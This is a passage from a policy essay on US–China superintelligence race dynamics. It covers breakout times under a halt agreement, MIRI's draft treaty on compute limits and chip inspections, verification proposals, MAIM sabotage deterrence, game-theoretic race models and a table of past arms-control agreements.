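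He also argues that the difference in capabilities is what counts, and that there is no finishing line that gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week earlier. If China's AI always stays nearly as good as America's, he thinks China is unlikely to lose its independence or its status as a great power. This favours a deal between near-equals, because each would gain less by cheating. But whether a rival four months behind is nearly as good depends on *k*. At a *k* of 1.5 it is still close, and at 10 it is as far behind as GPT-4 was behind Fable 5.

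Beijing's expectations may matter as much as any of this. Delaney thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost entirely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. That expectation would give China a reason to sprint to develop superintelligence itself, or to attack, even if its nuclear weapons would have protected it. Delaney also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. While that lasts, Beijing has less reason to want a deal or to cheat on one.

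## Whether cheating could be detected and stopped in time

A deal between two countries that would both like to win is stable if each can detect the other's cheating and respond before the other breaks out. The gap between them changes each country's breakout time.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country gains a decisive advantage once it is 24 months of progress ahead of its rival, measured at the pace before the deal. Both countries agree to stop, but one secretly continues. AI helps with its research, so each month its hidden project makes two months of progress at the earlier pace. If the countries were level when they agreed to stop, the cheating country needs 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If it was already 12 months of progress ahead, it needs only 6. If it was 12 months behind, it needs 18, because it has to catch up first and so must make 36 months of progress in total.

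| Breakout time | Level countries | Leader, 12 months ahead | Laggard, 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret project at 2 times the old pace | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Secret project at 4 times the old pace | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |

Suppose detection and response together take 9 months. In the first row, neither country can get away with cheating if they are level. If one is ahead, the leader can get away with it, with three months to spare, but the laggard can't. A lead makes cheating harder for the laggard and easier for the leader. With these numbers, the deal can withstand any gap shorter than six months.

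In the second row, the response comes too late to stop any country from breaking out. Level countries can each break out in 6 months. With a 12-month gap, the leader can break out in 3 months, and the laggard finishes just as the response arrives. Detection and response would therefore have to take less than 6 months in total for a deal between level countries, and less than 3 months for a deal with a 12-month gap.

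At any speed, the faster of the two possible cheats takes longest when the countries are level. This favours signing while the gap is small, but only for someone who thinks either government might cheat. McGuire, who worries about China cheating, would look at the laggard's column and conclude that a bigger gap is better, while officials in Beijing would look at the leader's column and conclude the opposite.

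The case assumes that both countries are equally good at catching each other. If better AI also makes for better spying, as McGuire expects, the country that is behind has less time to notice cheating and is worse at detecting it. The case also doesn't specify a response, the simplest of which is for the other country to restart its own programme. If that programme moves as fast as the cheater's, the cheater keeps its lead but can't extend it. A country that cheated for nine months at twice the old pace would be 18 months ahead of a rival it started level with, six months short of the lead it needs. If the rival has fewer chips and moves more slowly, restarting only delays the point at which the cheater gets that lead.

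### A treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted treaty text for a full halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that includes as many other countries as possible. They think an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between only the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. Countries that didn't join couldn't buy AI chips. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff who run the system.

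The treaty's main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that, so the limit is below the level companies had already reached in 2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must show its code and data to the coalition, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because nobody can withdraw weights that are already public.

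Both countries would live under the same limits, and Scher and colleagues admit that this gives up the American lead.

To enforce the limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to inspection. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so clusters below the declaration threshold would be of little use for banned training. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. They mention as a caveat the growing domestic chip industry in China, the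 country Washington would most want to check.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. By their figures for training speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would pass the limit above which training is banned in about 12 days. This would breach the agreement but fall far short of breakout. In a year, the site could do about eight times the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1. American companies have trained models with far more than that and none is superintelligent, so a site of this size is dangerous mainly if its owner has much better methods.

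### Why methods are harder to watch

Training methods are harder to monitor than chips, which take up space, draw power and come from factories. A method is an idea, so satellites can't see it and inspectors can't put a seal on it.

Better methods also weaken every limit on chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, close to Aschenbrenner's figure. After three years at that rate, 16 undeclared chips could do what takes 432 today. The coalition could lower its limits to match a steady decline, but it couldn't plan for a jump like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the same estimate, the transformer cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years' progress.

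The draft therefore also bans some research. The ban covers more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across many small sites, and better AI chips, but not specialised work such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview people who used to do the banned research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might still be doing it. Anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum abroad with their family. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 researchers, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work, which is few enough to track. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed.

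A government could therefore cheat in two stages. It could keep a small team working quietly on methods for years, then start using large numbers of chips only at the end. In the invented case, methods that doubled the project's speed would cut the breakout time between equals from 12 months to 6. The other side might notice nothing until those 6 months began.

AI that can do research makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that chips aren't training a new model than to verify what an existing model is doing. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't good enough at AI research for this to matter much. That may be changing if Amodei is right that AI has since begun to speed up work on its successors. A data centre could use a legal model for banned research while appearing to serve customers.

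### What works now and what has to be built

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible agreements by whether governments could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort. It judges that rules about what data centres may compute, including compute limits and halts, can't be verified today but could be in five years. Detailed rules for AI weapons do badly on both dates. The report is optimistic even though it assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that methods will improve quickly, and that armies will use AI for secret work. But its optimism depends on governments wanting a verification system enough to build it. Scher is one of the report's many co-authors and also worked on the MIRI draft, so the agreement between the two isn't fully independent.

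The hard part is proving that a computation was legal without revealing it. No army will let a foreign inspector read its files, and no company wants to hand over its model. Harack and colleagues propose the following:

1. When a data centre runs a job, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that matches only that exact code and data and doesn't reveal either.
2. The operator later takes the code and data to a neutral data centre, which both governments have built and guard together.
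3. Software there checks that they match the commitment. If the operator has swapped a file, they won't.
4. The software then tests whether the job broke any rules, and tells the other side only the result.

Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce the commitments. Designing new features into chips would take years and might need the help of Nvidia and Huawei. Each government would also worry about hidden functions, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The alternative is to put separate devices on the network cables between chips. Older factories can make these devices, so both sides could watch the production. Harack and colleagues think the devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but say that the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are open questions.

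Scher and colleagues don't want to wait for any of this. Their treaty starts with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Operators might also have to connect their chips with slow cables, which would hinder training a model more than running one, because training needs much more traffic between chips. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the chips must be turned off. An inspector can confirm that a chip is off far more easily than confirm that it is doing only permitted work. The most drastic deal, turning the chips off, may therefore be the easiest to verify at declared sites, although it also rewards cheating the most.

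These methods can't find undeclared data centres, however well they work at declared ones. To find those, governments have to rely on satellites, spies, sales records and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 mechanisms, grouped into six layers that could back each other up, but warns that a system is only as robust as its weakest part.

The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. But the executive council has to approve each one by consensus, and China and the United States both sit on it, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look bad, but governments also refuse inspections to protect ordinary military secrets, so the other side would lose time arguing about what the refusal meant. This seems to me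 the worst flaw in the draft, and better sensors wouldn't fix it.

### What happens after a breach

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves how to respond to a violation for later research, but Scher and colleagues propose a procedure. An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation failed, the other members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence could hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression, but a nuclear power whose data centres had been bombed seems unlikely to keep that promise.

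A country can also leave the agreement openly, but it must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its declared chip clusters or make them permanently useless. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers may fail, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions.

Destroying AI chips could give the treaty's members much more time to respond to cheating. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a cheater might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, so even a slow response would be enough. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors can monitor it, and they accept a shorter breakout time as a result. The treaty's council could still cap how many new chips the world makes each year, so that no country builds up a stockpile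 and then leaves.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain both countries without a treaty. A government that sees a rival close to building superintelligence has reason to fear the outcome whether or not the rival can control the system, so it will sabotage the project rather than wait. The rival can foresee this, so it has little reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They believe the superpowers are already in this situation.

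The attacks they have in mind escalate in steps, starting with spying. The second step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt training data or model weights so that the finished model performs poorly. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes, then threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect itself. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

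They reject both sides of the argument about whether to build a lead first. They call a treaty without verification "toothless" and expect countries to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. But they warn, as Katzke and Futerman do, that an American crash programme would invite attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more open to a lead. It allows that the world might not need to cooperate on AI development if chip controls and very strong security around model weights kept the United States ahead.

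MAIM mostly affects response time. Hackers who are already inside a rival's network can act within hours, whereas sanctions take months to have an effect. Sabotage also slows the project, and halving its speed doubles the time it still needs. But a fast response doesn't make up for slow detection. If detection takes seven of the nine months in the hypothetical case, a breakout that takes six months would be complete before even an instant response.

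### Seeing too little and seeing too much

The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that countries may not detect a rival's AI progress in time to stop it. Governments can watch chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is harder to see. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior officials in Washington, although American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years. Progress could also come too quickly for spies to report, or be spread over many laboratories. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and argues that such a threat works only if others can recognise a particular stage of progress and intervene before it is too late.

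False alarms are just as dangerous as missed cheating. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, which Washington mistakes for a sprint towards advanced AI and attacks. Under mutual assured destruction, a government has to strike only after the other side has, when there is usually little doubt that an attack has happened. Under MAIM, it has to strike beforehand, based on a forecast. If intelligence agencies made 100 judgements about rival projects over a decade, and each had a 1 percent chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 63 percent. Waiting for better evidence would reduce that risk but increase the detection time.

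A government that expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence may decide to strike its rival's data centres first. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives an attacker cover. But a country that blames a sabotaged training run on bad luck hasn't learned that its rival is willing to attack, so it isn't deterred. It might also blame a genuine accident on its rival.

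Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They want both countries to agree on what each step of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities, and develop cyberattacks effective enough that neither needs to use missiles. They also suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that a government can show that its data centres only serve customers. Eventually, AI inspectors might examine a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules. AI Frontiers objects that such inspectors don't exist and might not until after the most dangerous period has passed.

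In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later responded to critics of MAIM. They restate the claim that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and they still look to stabilising measures to accompany MAIM. Their prediction may well be right despite poor visibility, since frightened governments may attack with or without clear information about a rival's progress. If so, MAIM describes a danger at least as much as a solution. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is less sure of the premise and cites MAIM as an example of the hype among technologists about AI's effect on deterrence.

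It is also somewhat unclear how mutual the arrangement is meant to be. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's inventors, tells American readers that MAIM is designed "to maintain strategic advantage" and that the United States must threaten retaliation against any rival project aimed at superintelligence. By the inventors' own logic, China may threaten American projects in the same way, and the United States has to remain vulnerable to that threat.

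MAIM starts to resemble an arms control agreement enforced by sabotage once it includes inspections, agreed thresholds and a promise not to bury data centres. The MIRI draft, which includes a right to bomb violators, is similar. But its inspectors would be looking before anyone suspected a breach, which should mean fewer attacks on the wrong target.

At present, each country can probably monitor the other about as well as it needs to, though only by accident. According to AI Frontiers, American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, because their security is poor and China is a closed society. If the United States is ahead, China needs to monitor it well, because China has less time to react. In the hypothetical case, the United States needs six months to break out, so it would fail if leaks let China notice within two months and respond within three. The United States could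 take more than a year to notice and respond, because China, as the laggard, needs 18 months to break out. Aschenbrenner's plan would stop the leaks and widen the American lead, so China would have less information and less time to react. To make a deal stable after that, the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors see some of what it had just secured.

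## What formal models say about the size of the gap

Breakout times show whether a country could get away with cheating, but not whether it would want to. A government that could win a secret sprint may refuse because it fears what it would be building, while one with a poor chance may try anyway because it expects to lose otherwise. Game theorists have built several models of this choice and disagree about whether a small gap makes it more dangerous. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing, and whether a country gains anything by waiting.

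### Close rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later extended. In the model, two countries race to build a dangerous technology. Each decides how much of its research capability to devote to safety, which slows it down. The winner uses the technology, and the less it has devoted to safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that ruins both countries. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity between the countries if its rival wins safely. At an enmity of 0.9, losing is therefore nearly as bad as a disaster.

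In the 2016 version, the country that performs better always wins. The leader's best safety level is then its lead in capability divided by the enmity, where complete safety counts as 1 and lowers performance as much as losing one unit of capability. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead does best with complete safety. If it is 0.3 ahead, its best safety level falls to a third, and the race ends in disaster two times in three. If the countries are exactly level, neither takes any safety precautions, and disaster is certain.

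Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which luck also affects who wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory. They compare countries that know only their own capability with countries that also know their rival's. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut back on safety to try to win. In a very decisive race, the added risk when countries are close outweighs the reduced risk when they are far apart, so knowing the rival's capability makes disaster more likely on average. In less decisive races, it makes disaster less likely. In the example they plot, the effect reverses at a decisiveness of 6, where a country whose performance is 0.1 higher wins about 65 percent of the time.

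Secrecy can also do harm. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

If Aschenbrenner is right that a three-month lead could win everything, inspections have a drawback, because two close rivals would learn from them how close they are. If the agreement then collapsed, both would race more recklessly than if they had never known. But countries in this model can't make agreements, so it shows how dangerous a close race is but provides little evidence about whether close rivals could agree to avoid one.

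### When a gap is worse than a tie

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, draft) gives countries a reason to wait, which changes the result. Each country has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which rises at random over time. In every round it can wait or try to use the technology, choosing either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. At level 3 there is no danger left. A disaster is worse for each country than losing, and how bad losing is depends on the enmity between them.

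In one example, a laggard at level 1 has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it uses the technology. If it catches up to level 2, it can use an equally powerful version with only a 1 percent chance of disaster.

A laggard gambles at level 1 if it dreads losing and its crude version has a decent chance of working. In that case, the total risk falls as the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the crude version is unlikely to work, the laggard waits, and the total risk rises as it catches up. If the laggard gambles, the leader may also hurry, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

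This effect is absent from the 2016 model because nobody in it learns anything by waiting. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a country that is level has a fair chance of reaching the safe version first, so it can wait, while a laggard expects its rival to get there first. Stafford and colleagues caution that they compare a tie with a gap only because knowledge levels in their model come in whole steps. They expect a laggard to grow more careful as the gap shrinks, even before it draws level.

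In the same model, alignment research can raise the total risk of disaster, which complicates the proposal that Washington share its own. In an example with low enmity, neither country uses its most powerful version before mastering it if each attempt has more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If research lowers that chance to just under 17 percent, both use it at every stage, and the total risk rises. Hostile rivals would have used it anyway, so for them the same research is more likely to reduce the risk. The proposal therefore probably suits the United States and China better than it would suit friendly countries.

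### Two identical countries

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries could both hold back. In their model, the countries are identical, so there is no gap between them. Each develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build it gets a payoff of A and the second gets B, but if either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of finishing first.

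Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c is less than 1.6, both countries accelerate, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 1.6, holding back together is stable, and the situation is close to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

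Accelerating together is also stable, however large c is. If one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so slowing down only makes the other more likely to come second. In this model, fear can make an agreement possible, but both countries will still race if each expects the other to.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Holding back is then easier to sustain if AGI is likely to be far away and ordinary AI brings higher returns when both countries develop it at the normal pace. This is because a country that cheated would lose those returns for a long time after its rival retaliated. By the same reasoning, an agreement gets harder to keep as AGI approaches.

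### Adding a lead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one side can have a lead and a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. In its terms, Armstrong and Emery-Xu both set the harm from a catastrophe at zero, which is a large part of why close rivals in their models take such large risks. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

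Two countries each choose once whether to race or pause. Four quantities decide what they do:

- The gap is the leader's advantage in a combined measure of computing power, research progress and economic size. It is 0 when the countries are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how far below zero a catastrophe lies. At W = 1 and C = 3, a catastrophe is three times as far below losing as winning is above it.
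- Uncertainty, σ, is how much luck matters. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that races gains 0.15 on the scale used to measure the gap, but its safety level s is 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They base the safety level on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses takes no such risk.

Write r for the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. For the leader, r is 1 / (1 + e^(gap/σ)), and for the laggard it is 1 minus that. Write B for (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing helps. A country then prefers to pause:

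- alongside a rival that pauses, if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1
- even against a rival that races, if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × r − 1

Each formula applies to both the leader and the laggard, giving four thresholds. In the first case that Roussel and colleagues plot, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, and the formulas simplify to C ≥ 5.18r − 1 and C ≥ 19.73r − 1. Their paper shows the results only as curves, so the numbers that follow are new calculations from its formulas.

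When the countries are level, r is one half for both. A joint pause can hold once C reaches 1.6, but it is the only stable outcome only from 8.9. In between, either a pause or a race is stable. Here are the payoffs for level countries when C is 3:

| Level countries, C = 3 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **US races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

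This is another trust dilemma, in which the United States should pause if it thinks there is at least a 48 percent chance that China will. The two earlier dilemmas required less trust, with thresholds of about 11 and 33 percent.

If the United States has a lead of 0.1, the chance it needs to see that China will pause falls to 17 percent, but how sure China must be that the United States will pause rises to 86 percent.

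The next table shows which outcomes are stable at each gap, depending on C. The names in the headings come from Roussel and colleagues.

| Gap | Only a race (Preemption) | A race or a joint pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Only a joint pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
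| 0.134 | below 3.1 | never | never | above 3.1 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the temptation to sprint peaks slightly off parity, although they write that it peaks when states are neck and neck. The range in which a race is the only stable outcome is widest at a gap of about 0.13, just under the 0.15 that a country gains by racing. The worst lead is therefore one that the laggard can only just erase by cutting corners. If cutting corners gained four months and the other proportions stayed the same, the worst lead would be about three and a half months.

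With a larger lead, the leader is willing to pause even while the laggard races. At a gap of 0.2, a leader that does so still wins 62 percent of the time. The laggard is the obstacle to a pause, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. It also takes the 15 percent risk only in the cases where it wins, and it would have lost most of those without racing. This is why being further behind doesn't make the laggard more willing to pause. Its threshold for pausing rises with the gap, towards 4.2.

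C is easier to judge as a risk a government would accept. At W = 1, a government will take up to a 1/(1 + C) chance of catastrophe to turn a certain loss into a win. That is nearly 40 percent when C is 1.6, about 25 percent when C is 3.1 and 10 percent when C is 8.9. Someone who truly believed "Better dead than Red" would have a C below zero and would race if level or behind.

If both governments would accept a risk of around 30 percent, they can keep a pause when they are level, but not when one leads by 0.1 or more. If they would accept at most 15 percent, a pause between level countries still requires trust, and a lead of 0.1 removes that need. The model therefore favors the lead-first camp if Beijing is already very afraid of losing control, and the advocates of an early agreement if its fear is only moderate. Beijing's fear matters most because, when the US leads, whether a joint pause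 can hold depends on the highest risk China would accept.

In this model, a "pause" is an agreement to build superintelligence with great care, so one country still wins, as it would in a race, but safely. At a gap of 0.2, a pausing laggard accepts an 88 percent chance of losing everything except its survival. The leader keeps the agreement because it expects to win. The firm pause at the bottom of the table looks to me more like surrender by a frightened laggard than a treaty. A full halt would take away the leader's expected victory and bring back its commitment problem, which hardly appears in this model.

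The thresholds also depend heavily on the other assumptions. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the figures for level countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. If instead the winner's advantage drops to 0.7, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A government would therefore prefer a pause at a much lower level of fear if it doubts that superintelligence is within reach, or expects life under a rival that has it to be tolerable.

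Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that followed. These are decent evidence of growing concern among researchers and Western publics up to 2025, but weak evidence about Trump and Xi, who would have to sign an agreement. Trump opposes any slowdown, and none of this shows what risk Xi would accept.

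### Trading technology for restraint

The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a draft, finds that sharing technology can work where money fails. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In this model, a leader and a laggard accumulate discoveries in ordinary AI, which pay off at once. Any new discovery could also turn out to be the breakthrough, called transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which one will be. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both countries. Under a deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. Under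 the deal, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first and keeps it, the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology for free, and both suffer fewer accidents.

If the leader pays the laggard not to race, the gap can still grow. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead, and a laggard five behind would give up. Once the gap reaches five, the leader can stop paying without starting a race. A laggard four behind can see that the payments are about to end, so it resumes racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying when the gap reaches three. The laggard foresees that too, so the deal collapses before it starts. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

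Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again, and that threat makes the leader honor the agreement. Of the solutions in these models, sharing best addresses the leader's commitment problem, though only before the breakthrough. Agreements based on payments can also hold if discoveries come slowly, and in some cases they work where sharing doesn't.

A deal can depend on the gap being neither too small nor too large, a possibility neither camp describes. As the gap grows, the leader gains less from a deal, since it would probably win anyway, while the laggard gains more. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, a leader three or more ahead prefers to keep everything, and both accept a deal only at a gap of two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

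This pattern appears when the breakthrough matters a great deal and ordinary AI brings moderate benefits. If ordinary AI brings little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or takes a deal, so a large gap prevents a race. If it brings very large benefits, both countries do research whatever the gap, and no bargain holds. Lower stakes can also prevent a bargain. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard would give up at any gap, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

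The model also covers the case where the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. A laggard that cheats can keep receiving the leader's discoveries if its own research fails. This breaks the deal for some parameter values, but for others the laggard still complies, mainly because the breakthrough is far off, or because accidents are likely or severe and would also reveal the secret research.

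Stafford and Trager's example of a real bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had thought could build one within a decade. From late 1967 the superpowers revised the text to guarantee access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, since those countries were close enough to a bomb to be worth offering concessions to and far enough away to accept them. The evidence is mixed. One historian denies that the treaty was such a trade, and some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

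Timing is the main difficulty for the United States and China, because the bargain depends on the breakthrough being a long way off. In the example with a gap of two, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, and the deal lasts 25 rounds on average. If superintelligence could arrive within a year or two, China would give up its chance of winning for very little in return.

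China also gets a good deal of American technology already. ChinaTalk estimates that following American work has halved the gap. This resembles the sharing that Stafford and Trager describe, except that China promises nothing in return. Better security at American laboratories would give Washington something to trade. But if Washington then traded none of the technology, the gap would grow, and China would become less and less able to threaten the United States.

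### What the models leave out

The models of Roussel and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues have only one round, so nobody can respond to a country that cheats, and it keeps its whole advantage. As a rough correction, suppose the other side notices and reacts early enough to halve what a country gains by racing, from 0.15 to 0.075, while the danger stays the same. In the worked case, the C at which evenly matched countries can keep a pause then falls from 1.6 to 0.8. At a gap of 0.1, it falls from 2.8 to 1.6. The worst gap also shrinks, from 0.13 to about 0.06. This correction ignores the risks that the other side takes when it reacts, but it suggests that faster detection would help at least as much as a different gap would.

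None of these models includes an intelligence explosion. In Stafford and Trager's model, discoveries come at the same rate however much a country already knows, so a lead does not tend to widen by itself. These models can't capture the incentive a laggard has to race or attack now if it expects its rival to pull away quickly.

War and sabotage are also missing, but Root (2026) includes them in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper. In his simplest game between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first each make the outcome worse. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated rounds can instead help countries hold back, so the effect of repetition seems to depend on what a country can do to its rival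 between rounds. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both sides.

Most of the models also assume the governments agree about the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, if one government puts C at 5 and the other at 1, evenly matched countries race, because a pause requires both estimates to be above 1.6.

Finally, nobody knows how to convert a gap of 0.1, or of two discoveries, into months. Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and economic size into one number, but the United States and China are very far apart in computing power and fairly close in research progress. The United States might be well past the worst gap if measured by its chips, but right at it if measured by its lead of about half a year in models.

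## What past arms agreements show about parity and lead

The record of arms control is better evidence of how frightened governments behave than the formal models are, because great powers have accepted, refused and broken agreements both when they were nearly equal and when one was far ahead.

| Agreement | Balance of power | Main terms | Checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles Treaty (1919), air clause | Victors dictated to a defeated Germany | No German air force | Allied inspectors in the 1920s | Germany announced an air force in 1935 |
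| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | US ahead in building capacity | Battleships in the ratio 5:5:3 for the US, Britain and Japan | No inspectors, but shipyards are hard to hide | Japan gave notice in 1934; it ended in 1936 |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | American nuclear monopoly | An international authority would control nuclear materials | International inspectors | The Soviet Union refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five nuclear powers and everyone else | Others forgo the bomb and get civil technology | Inspectors in non-nuclear states | Still in force; North Korea left |
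| SALT I (1972) | Rough parity | Freeze on missile launchers | Satellites | Ran its five years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Rough parity | Two missile defence sites each, later one | Satellites | US left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Rough parity | No biological weapons | None | Still in force; the Soviet Union cheated |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Rough parity | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Satellites and inspectors | US left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
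| START I (1991) | Rough parity | 6,000 long-range warheads each, by agreed counting rules | Satellites and inspectors | Ran its full term, to 2009 |

### Terms offered from a lead

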